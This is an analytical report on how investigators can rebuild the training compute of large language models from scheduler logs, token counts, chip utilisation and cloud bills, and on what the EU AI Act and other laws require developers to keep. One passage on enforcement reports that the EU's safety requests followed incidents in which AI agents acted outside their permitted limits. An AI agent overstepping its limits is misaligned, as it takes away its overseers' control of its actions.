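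By the time Meta trained Llama 3, software was handling nearly all the failures. Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work, so a logbook like the one for OPT would have missed most of them. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its figures cover only 54 days of a run that would have taken about 67 days even without interruptions, so they leave out roughly two weeks or more.

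The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, has published much more for its OLMo models, including the training data, the code and the Weights & Biases logs. It also released checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, so an outsider can work out the token count and compare the logs with the saved weights. Its energy figures are less complete, because *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) estimates total power draw by multiplying the measured draw of one server by the number of servers. This is reasonable, but it can't show whether other servers were idle or doing different work.

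### Records that other companies hold

A cloud company's bill shows the type of machine, the number of hours and the price. The usage report behind the bill often breaks this down by hour or by machine. An investigator can use these records to get N · L and the chip's peak rate H. Businesses normally keep invoices for years for tax and accounting. Large customers often reserve machines in advance and pay for them even when they are idle, so the bill can show more hours than the scheduler's records.

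Some developers own their servers but keep them in a colocation centre, which rents out space, power and cooling. The operator usually measures how much electricity each customer uses, and may have delivery records showing when the servers arrived. It normally has no information about the jobs run on them.

A developer that owns both the servers and the building usually still buys electricity, so the power company has meter readings that can give a rough estimate of compute. An H100 has a power limit of about 700 watts, so Meta's 16,384 GPUs could draw up to 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. At this power and the speed Meta reported, the chips would do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP per gigawatt-hour, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 5 gigawatt-hours.

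If the whole site used only 1 gigawatt-hour during the training period, it could not have done 10^25 FLOP on these chips, even if they had run at their peak 16-bit rate throughout. A much higher reading would be weak evidence of a training run that large, because the meter covers everything in the building and the chips also use power when answering customers' requests.

Outside records contain less detail than the developer's own, but an investigator can trust them more. A developer can edit its own scheduler database or delete its telemetry without anyone outside noticing. To change a bill or a meter reading, it would need help from another company, which would usually lose money by recording too little. A cloud company that has invested in the developer is less independent, but its records would still survive if the developer lost its files or went out of business.

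A company may still control records that it stores on another company's servers. Neptune's customers controlled what their software sent to the tracker, and some could delete whole projects through its website. AWS customers can delete a cluster and its Slurm records. An investigator therefore needs to find out where a record was stored, who created it, and who could have changed it.

Outside companies also can't always restore what a customer loses. In February 2026, OpenAI was missing audit-log entries for events such as the creation and deletion of API keys, which give programs access to its models. It asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for help, but Azure had no detailed log of changes to the database, and OpenAI had to recover what it could from other sources (OpenAI, 2026). These weren't training records, but the same problem could affect those too.

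An outside company could record much more if it ran the training itself. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform for doing this. During training, the platform records the input files, settings, container image, hardware use and resulting model, and then signs the record. Users can upload data and choose settings but can't run their own code, which prevents them from interfering with the records. Developers of large language models write much of their own training code, so they could not use a platform with this restriction. The prototype also handles only a few simple kinds of model, using Google's TensorFlow software.

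## Which records are enough to rebuild the number

A set of records is sufficient if an outsider can use it to recalculate a model's training compute, within a stated margin of error, without trusting the developer's summary. In the EU, the obvious margin is the 30 percent that the European Commission allows providers. Plausibility is a weaker standard because a declared figure only has to fit what outsiders already know.

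The two standards can differ widely. If an investigator knows only that a developer ran 16,000 H100 GPUs for three months, declarations of 2.5 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP would both be plausible, because training usually achieves between 20 and 60 percent of the chips' peak, according to Erben and colleagues.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the missing utilisation

Meta released its largest Llama 3 model as Llama 3.1 405B. The model is dense and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based formula applies directly:

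6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The formula leaves out attention, but that makes little difference here. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that accounts for the 5 percent of training that used very long texts. It gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

The published token total is itself a summary, so the hardware has to provide the check. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The European Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in its own examples, which gives:

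30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That figure is 45 percent above Meta's and well outside the margin. An investigator who relied on it alone might accuse Meta of understating its compute. The two figures agree only if the chips averaged about 35 percent of their peak.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training on distributed hardware, gives Meta's utilisation as 38 to 43 percent. At 41 percent, the hardware-based figure falls to 4.5 × 10^25, which is within the margin. The remaining gap is probably time when the job was down or doing other work. On 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours is 78 days, but the computation would have taken only 67 days at the speed Meta reported. A log of restarts and training stages would show how the other 11 days were spent.

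Meta worked out its utilisation from the model's architecture, so an independent check would still need readings from the chips. These wouldn't have to be precise, because any measured average utilisation between 24 and 45 percent would put the hardware-based figure within 30 percent of Meta's.

An investigator who only wants to know which thresholds the run crossed needs even less. The GPU-hours and chip type are enough to place it between the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the US threshold of 10^26. The chips would have had to average below 9 percent of peak for the total to fall under the EU threshold, or above 91 percent for it to exceed the US one, and neither is realistic for this run.

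### What a utilisation record has to include

A percentage is of little use unless the investigator knows what it is a percentage of. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering language models' training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. That is 56 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, but 70 percent of the fastest rate that H100s reach in practice on matrix multiplication. Using the 70 percent figure in the EU formula, which uses the theoretical peak, would overstate the compute by a quarter and use up most of the error margin.

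The safest record to keep is the rate in FLOP/s per chip. The rate in *Deep Ignorance* varied by only about 0.3 percent from one training run to another. If that is typical, a developer that has lost its utilisation records could get a good estimate of the rate by timing the same code on the same type of chip.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the missing active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active per token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the pre-training data.

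| Parameters used in 6 · P · D | Result |
|---|---|
| 37 billion (active) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 671 billion (total) | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The results are on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold, so an investigator who had the token count and the model's total size, but not the active count, could put the model in the wrong legal class.

GPU-hours can rule out the higher result, 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections but the same peak speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. In that time, the chips could have done at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.0 × 10^25 in 8-bit, and the 8-bit figure is a third of the higher result.

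But the GPU-hours aren't enough to confirm the lower result, because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for some of the training. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the run would total just under 10^25 operations at 50 percent utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 at 60 percent.

The reported GPU-hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other published figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. That leaves about 120,000 hours of the reported total for later stages. The figures are therefore plausible, but they all come from DeepSeek.

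An investigator can recalculate the active count from the configuration file alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, provides the figures needed to do this for its Beam model. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers and uses 8 of them per token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers, for a total of 39.3 million parameters.

- All the experts together have 256 × 49 × 39.3 million = 493.3 billion parameters.
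- The experts active for one token have 8 × 49 × 39.3 million = 15.4 billion.
- The rest of the model, calculated from its dimensions in the same way, has 8.0 billion, which belong in both totals.

This gives 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters, the same figures Reflection reports. A file of Beam's weights would show that there are 256 experts, but not that the model uses 8 at a time.

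### Runs that stop and restart

Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and Reflection published several measures of how well the run used them. The hardware-based compute figure can fall inside or outside the EU margin, depending on which measures an investigator uses.

| Calculation from Reflection's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| 21 percent utilisation, the steady rate between restarts | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
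| 18 percent, the average including the slow periods after restarts | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 18 percent, counting only the 77 percent of the time spent on steps that Reflection kept | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Architecture-based, 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The top two results are 64 and 41 percent above the architecture-based figure. Allowing for lost time reduces the gap to about 8 percent. Part of the remaining gap may come from averaging utilisation over steps rather than time, which gives too little weight to slow steps.

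Reflection counted 103 recoveries. The median recovery took about 10 minutes to reach the next training step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before returning to full speed. The cluster also spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other work.

A sample of the logs could be misleading. Productive time rose from 73 percent to 92 percent after Reflection fixed its software before the last fifth of the steps, so an investigator with logs from only the final days would overestimate productive time for the whole run.

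### Reinforcement learning with heavy sampling

After pre-training, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, using more than twice the GPU time of pre-training. For every GPU that updated the weights, another 3.9 to 5.4 generated the model's attempts at tasks, which is called sampling. Erben and colleagues would count this sampling because the training depends on what the current model produces.

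Reflection's table of utilisation figures covers pre-training and the long-text stages after it, but not reinforcement learning. If all 10,500 GPUs had run at their peak for four weeks of reinforcement learning, they would have done 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Including pre-training, Beam would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if these GPUs averaged about 12 percent of their peak. Median utilisation in the long-text stages was 13.7 percent for texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent for texts of 512,000, so the table doesn't settle whether Beam passed the threshold.

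Token counts could be enough to rebuild the number if the sampling servers logged the right ones. Each of Beam's attempts at a task ran over many turns, and every turn resubmitted the conversation so far. The servers reused stored results for more than 94 percent of that input, so adding up the lengths of all requests would overstate the input the chips processed by a factor of more than 16. Counting only the text the model wrote would miss more than half the tokens, because for much of the run the chips processed more new input than they generated. A useful log separates reused input, newly processed input and generated tokens.

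Chip readings also need a correction. To save memory during reinforcement learning, Reflection recalculated all the intermediate results, which added a second forward pass. The training chips did about 8 operations per parameter per token, a third more than the 6 in the EU count.

Beam also used a separate judge model to review some of the attempts. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that such a model uses to produce its judgements, but not the compute used to train it. The judge's servers therefore need their own logs.

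To finish the model, Reflection trained one version for long, multi-step tasks and another for safe behaviour, then combined them by distillation. If the final model started from the weights from reinforcement learning, the compute used for that training counts. If it started from an earlier checkpoint and learned only from the outputs of the reinforcement-learned version, the provider could arguably leave out all four weeks under the EU's exclusion for parent models. A record of which weights the final model started from would settle the question.

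### Runs spread over several sites

Some developers train one model on hardware in different places. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* describes INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on pooled resources, with software that manages the participating machines. One operator's scheduler might not cover the whole run, so an investigator would need scheduler entries from every site showing when each machine joined and left.

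The token count is easier to reconstruct, as long as the records show whether each site logged its own tokens or the total for the whole run. If five sites all logged the total, adding their logs would give five times the true figure.

Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could also evade cloud companies' checks by splitting a run among several providers. They note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU authority would often need another government's help to get the missing records.

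### Weights inherited from an earlier model

If a developer starts from another company's weights and gets only a declaration of the compute behind them, its records aren't sufficient.

An error in that declaration can change a company's legal duties. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP modifying DeepSeek-V3. Under the European Commission's test, a modifier becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company exceeds that threshold if the original compute is calculated from the active parameter count, but uses only about 3 percent of the original compute if it is calculated from the total parameter count.

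Merged models also raise a counting problem. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the combined weights, which would be 10^26 FLOP. An investigator needs the records for all ten models and must know whether any share a common ancestor, to avoid counting its training twice.

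### What the Joint Research Centre study recommends

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both the hardware-based and the architecture-based figure. They would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to each formula, or make a third estimate from energy use. They consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already gives the Commission power to request information.

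Allowing a tenfold gap tests only whether a figure is plausible. The test would catch somebody who used DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, which gives a figure 18 times too high, but a provider could understate one of its figures fivefold and still pass. The experts have a reason to be lenient, since estimates from public information can differ by a factor of two. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the difference was a factor of about 1.4, which is already more than 30 percent. With good records, the test could be much stricter, as Beam's 8 percent gap shows.

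Erben and colleagues also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two figures, an average that leans towards the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, assuming 50 percent utilisation, this gives 4.5 × 10^25, about 18 percent above the architecture-based figure. This makes the estimate worse because it mixes a good count with a guess. It would be better to use the count as the answer and the guess only as a check.

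The study lists five items for providers to document: the hardware used in each phase, utilisation, the estimation method, the training time, and the architecture, including which parameters are active. Token counts are not listed separately, although the study elsewhere calls them essential to the architecture-based approach. A provider could therefore follow the list and still delete the token log, which gives the most accurate figure.

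For very large clusters, the experts would let regulators accept averages instead of logs from each GPU, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes individual logs unwieldy. But an average the developer calculated is another summary, so the regulator could accept it for routine reporting provided the developer keeps the underlying readings.

### Who doubts that records can settle it

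The experts don't think comparing figures can detect fraud. The provider supplies all the information, so it could falsify the figures in a consistent way. Erben and colleagues conclude direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

Source records are harder to fake than declared figures, because they have to agree with each other and with any records that outside companies hold.

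Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding system in 2023. As Erben and colleagues summarize it, chips would log their own activity, regulators would inspect the logs, and authorities would track chips through the supply chain. The experts think this could be highly effective, but the technology doesn't exist yet, and the system would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world.

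Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because smaller models often outperform larger ones. Training records can't be used to settle this objection, since it concerns whether the law should use compute at all. She also argues that the rules don't explain how to count compute for newer architectures and low-precision arithmetic. Erben and colleagues reply that the hardware-based approach works for any architecture. Their reply is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek-V3's hardware-based figure doubles if the investigator uses the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit one, and Beam's chip readings include recomputation that the EU count leaves out.

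### Record sets and the smallest sufficient one

The table covers only the jobs that the records describe. An investigator would still have to find out whether any jobs are missing.

| Records available | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Whether the model performs unusually well for its declared compute |
| Total parameters and dataset size | Very little, because mixture-of-experts models and repeated data can make the result many times too high or too low |
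| GPU-hours and chip type | An upper limit, which sometimes settles a threshold question |
| GPU-hours, chip type and an assumed utilisation | A plausible range, with the top about three times the bottom |
| GPU-hours, chip type, number format, measured utilisation and restart log | The operations the chips performed, including recomputation |
| Configuration and token log for every training stage | Direct training compute, usually to within a few percent if the investigator corrects for attention |
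| Configuration, token and sampling logs, and records for any inherited weights | Cumulative compute |

For a model with reinforcement learning or inherited weights, the smallest sufficient set has four parts:

1. The configuration in force at each stage, with the active parameters, input length and any frozen weights.
2. A log of the tokens processed at each stage, by step and time, with the steps that the run repeated after a failure.
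3. Logs from servers that generated or judged training data, showing which model they ran and how many tokens they actually processed.
4. The identity of the starting weights, with these same records for the model they came from.

The configuration and token log are enough to calculate the training compute of a model that a developer trained from scratch without generated data. The developer should still keep scheduler entries and chip readings. If someone has falsified the token log or lost part of it, the GPU-hours may be the only evidence that the chips did more work than the developer declared.

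## What EU law requires to be written down and kept

The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to write down how much compute they used for training, but it doesn't require them to keep the logs behind that figure. The Act's rule on keeping logs applies to a different kind of product, and its rules on storing documents for ten years cover documents that only summarise the training.

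### Documenting, retaining and preserving

A documentation duty requires a company to write down certain facts, but the company can then delete every file it used to work them out. A retention duty requires a company to keep an existing record for a set period. A preservation order prohibits a particular company from deleting records it would otherwise be free to delete.

| Provision | Kind of duty | Who must comply | Records covered | Period |
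|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including training compute | None |
| Article 54(3)(b) | Retention | EU representatives of providers outside the EU | A copy of that documentation | 10 years |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.1 | Documentation and retention | Companies that signed the Code | The documentation and its earlier versions | 10 years |
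| Article 18 | Retention | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Documents about the system | 10 years |
| Article 19 | Retention | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Logs of the system's operation | At least 6 months |
| Article 75a(6)(b) | Preservation order | Companies behind certain AI systems | Data and documents the AI Office considers necessary | Not specified |

Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission request information and test models. They are not in the table because they don't require anyone to keep anything.

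### The compute figure in the technical documentation

Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to "draw up and keep up-to-date" the model's technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. As of 27 July 2026, the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets no retention period for this documentation.

A provider can keep a document up to date by overwriting it. For example, a provider might document 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release, train the model further and later change the figure to 1.2 × 10^25. The new version satisfies Article 53, but an investigator would also want the old one, because it shows what the provider believed when it decided not to notify the Commission.

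Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. According to the copy in Prighter's *Annex XI*, a provider has to state how much computing went into the training, for example as a FLOP count, along with the training time and "other relevant details related to the training". The FLOP count is only an example, so a provider could argue that GPU-hours are enough. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk profile.

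The provider must also state the number of data points in its training data. This doesn't give an investigator the number of tokens processed, because training may go through the same data many times.

Annex XI also requires providers to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A meter reading would provide a rough check on the compute figure, but an energy figure estimated from the compute would not, because the two would agree automatically.

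The Commission can tighten these rules through delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law. Article 53(5) lets it specify how providers measure and calculate compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops. For example, it could require measured utilisation or add the number of tokens processed to the list. It probably could not also set a retention period for the underlying readings, because Article 53(5) covers methods of measurement rather than storage.

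Companies that build the model into their own products receive less information. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the architecture and the number of parameters, but not training compute or training time. A company that modifies a model may need to know the original training compute to tell whether its modification used more than a third of that amount, but this list doesn't entitle it to the figure.

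### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some open models from the technical documentation requirements. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider must publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

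The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Meta declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, well above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so publishing the model's weights would not normally be enough to exempt it.

For a model near the threshold, the exemption depends on a training compute figure that an exempt provider doesn't have to document. Suppose a developer releases an open model that it believes took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a former employee later claims that the true total was 1.1 × 10^25, the AI Office may have no documentation to check the claim against.

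### Where the ten-year periods come from

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Article 54(3)(b), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the representative to keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market. The open-source exemption applies here too, with the same limit.

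The Act sets no retention period for the documentation of a provider based in the EU, because such a provider doesn't need a representative. If a US company and the French developer Mistral released similar models on the same day, the US company's representative would have to keep its compute figure for ten years. Mistral would presumably have to keep its documentation while the model was on the market, since the AI Office could request it, but the Act doesn't settle whether Mistral must keep it afterwards.

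Article 54 also doesn't specify who keeps the copy if the representative resigns. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why, and an investigator would be especially likely to want the copy in that situation.

The other ten-year period for general-purpose models comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

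Under Measure 1.1 of the Code's Transparency chapter, signatories update their documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after they placed the model on the market. The Act sets no fixed retention period for Mistral, but Mistral accepted one by signing the Code. A signatory that raises its training compute figure from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP also has to keep the version with the lower figure, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

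The Code remains voluntary. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve them through legally binding implementing acts, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 53, but Article 53 sets no ten-year period that the alternative would have to match.

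### What the Code's form records about compute

The Code includes a Model Documentation Form that signatories can fill in. The form has fields for training time in wall-clock days (elapsed calendar time) and in hardware days (the number of accelerators multiplied by the days each one ran). It also has fields for the number of operations and the method the provider used to measure or estimate it.

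Signatories round hardware days to one significant figure and operations to two. Rounding operations is harmless because it changes the figure by at most 5 percent. Rounding hardware days can change the figure by up to a third, which is more than the Commission's 30 percent margin.

For example, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B are 1.285 million GPU-days, which the form would record as 1 × 10^6. The table below converts each figure to compute using the H100's peak 16-bit throughput and Meta's 41 percent utilisation.

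| GPU-days used | Hardware-based compute | Compared with Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.285 million (unrounded) | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 percent higher |
| 1 million (rounded) | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 percent lower |

The rounded figure looks closer to Meta's declaration only because rounding removed more than a fifth of the GPU time. An investigator using the form would not see that the GPU-hours exceed the computation by 11 days. If the form is the only surviving record, its hardware days are precise enough to reveal a very large error, but not a 30 percent one.

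The method entry could be more useful, depending on how much the signatory writes. A signatory that gives the active parameters, token count and utilisation for each stage supplies most of the inputs to both formulas. An investigator would learn almost nothing from an entry that says only that the signatory multiplied parameters by tokens by six.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations, which would include accidentally overwriting a file. The measure doesn't require signatories to store files in a way that would reveal their own deliberate changes.

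Measure 1.3 refers to the documented information, so it covers the compute figure and the description of the method. It does not cover source records such as the scheduler database or the chip readings, although the phrase "evidence of compliance" could suggest that signatories must keep them.

Under Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk also commit to keeping detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations they ran and the safety measures they took. They also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment. An investigator could get the number of active parameters from the architecture description, but would not find the token count or the GPU-hours in any of these records.

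### The rules for high-risk systems

Articles 18 and 19 apply to high-risk AI systems. An AI system is a finished product, which can include a general-purpose model as a component. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its purpose, such as biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product, regardless of how much compute was used in training.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep certain documents for ten years after placing the system on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists them as the technical documentation, the quality management records, the declaration that the system complies with EU law, and any documents from the outside bodies that assessed the system. EU member states must also ensure that the documents remain available if a provider in their territory goes bankrupt. Article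 54 contains no such requirement for the documentation of general-purpose models.

Article 19 does require companies to keep logs for at least six months. These are the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The crowd software's logs might show when somebody ran a search, but they wouldn't show how many GPUs trained the underlying model, which may have finished training years before anyone built the software.

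Neither article requires a developer to keep its training logs today. Both cover a different product, high-risk systems, and neither applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

### Whether the Act implies a duty to keep training logs

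A lawyer could try to argue that Article 53 implies a duty to keep source records. It requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary, and a provider that has deleted its logs can't cooperate fully. It also refers to verifiable documentation, and nobody can properly verify a compute figure without source records.

The rest of the Act makes this reading hard to defend. When lawmakers wanted companies to keep logs, they specified in Article 19 which logs, who had to keep them and for how long. Articles 18 and 54 are just as explicit about documents. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a new power to order companies to retain data in certain cases, but it did not change Articles 53 and 54 or Annex XI.

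A provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP has a practical reason to keep its logs, because they are its best evidence if it has to show that it did not cross 10^25. A provider that crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission has the least reason to keep them, because its logs would prove the infringement.

### Requests for information and evaluations

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation or "any additional information" needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

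This wording is broad enough to cover source records. The Commission could request scheduler entries and token counts, if they still exist, because they help to show whether a provider should have notified it. Confidentiality is not an obvious ground for refusing, because the Act expects authorities to receive trade secrets and requires them to protect that information.

The Commission can't use Article 91 to obtain records that the provider has already deleted. Suppose a training run ends in March, the provider deletes the chip readings in June, and a request arrives in September. Neither Article 91 nor any other provision of the Act required the provider to keep the readings. The Commission could still ask how the provider calculated its figure, and could fine it for a misleading answer, but it would have little to check the answer against.

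If the request arrives before the provider deletes the readings, the provider still has the information when its duty to supply it begins, so deleting the readings would leave its answer incomplete. An early request could therefore protect the records it names, even though Article 91 doesn't mention deletion.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The article allows access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can also use this power to investigate systemic risks.

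Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The regulation also sets limitation periods for fines.

Evaluators with this much access could work out part of the compute figure. The weights show the total number of parameters, and the source code should show how many are active for each token. If the code includes the training program, they could run it on the same type of chip to measure its speed. They would still lack the number of tokens processed and GPU-hours used, which the weights and code don't normally contain. The hosting infrastructure is unlikely to help, because it runs the finished model and may be separate from the training cluster.

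The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access. Switching it off would protect the evaluation but leave a gap in the provider's logs. The provider should keep the Commission's instruction so that a later auditor doesn't mistake the gap for a deletion.

### Orders to preserve records

The Digital Omnibus added Article 75a, which explicitly lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The power applies when the Office supervises certain AI systems, mainly those whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

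It is debatable whether the AI Office could use this power to freeze training logs. The power covers a company that offers a chatbot based on its own model, and an order can include documents needed to check "the obligations under this Regulation", which include Article 53. But the AI Office has this power only to supervise AI systems, and Articles 91 and 92 govern requests and evaluations for models. The narrower reading, that the power does not extend to training logs, is more convincing, and a company that received such an order could challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. On either reading, the power would not cover a developer that only supplies its model to unrelated companies.

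When the AI Office supervises AI systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal them for the length of the inspection. Articles 91 and 92 give it no equivalent power over model providers.

The Commission might be able to use interim measures to make a model provider preserve its logs. Under the Implementing Regulation, it can order such measures before it opens proceedings against the provider. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must already have initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market, but its wording allows other measures. An order to preserve logs might qualify after a serious incident. It would be harder to justify for a doubtful compute figure, because the logs may be the only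 evidence of the infringement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so 24 August is more likely.

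Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other was for detailed summaries of training content and explanations of how companies comply with copyright law. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such a summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq says the group of more than 30 received the copyright requests. The requests don't show that any of the companies broke the law.

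It is not certain how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new Article 75a, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of simple requests and requires the provider to supply the information. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, which is the better reading if the AI Office sent them under Article 91.

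Neither Mondaq's article nor Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists training compute among the subjects of the requests. The copyright requests concerned the companies' failure to publish a required summary, which anyone could see. An understated compute figure is harder to notice, because providers don't have to publish their technical documentation.

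The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment. Tests in them could show how a finished model behaves, but for training compute the Commission would still depend on the records the provider chose to keep.

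## What other jurisdictions require

California, New York, Illinois, South Korea, China and the United Kingdom do not specifically require developers to keep the source records behind their training compute figures. Four of the six use compute to decide which developers a law covers, but don't require those developers to report the figure. Several set retention periods for other documents, usually five years.

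### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer has to know whether it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but it doesn't have to document its training compute or keep the records behind that figure.

*California SB 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but requires them to "retain the unredacted information for five years". If a developer redacts a training compute figure of 2 × 10^26 in its transparency report, it must keep the figure for five years, but it need not keep the token log or the scheduler entries the figure came from. The rule does not cover a figure that the developer leaves out of the report.

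Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are not about compute.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone a little further. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 calls the newer law "much narrower than its predecessor". According to LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years. But a safety protocol is a plan for handling risks, so this rule would not have required developers to keep training logs.

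### California's auditing laws of 2026

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Both regulate the auditors, and neither requires a developer to document anything.

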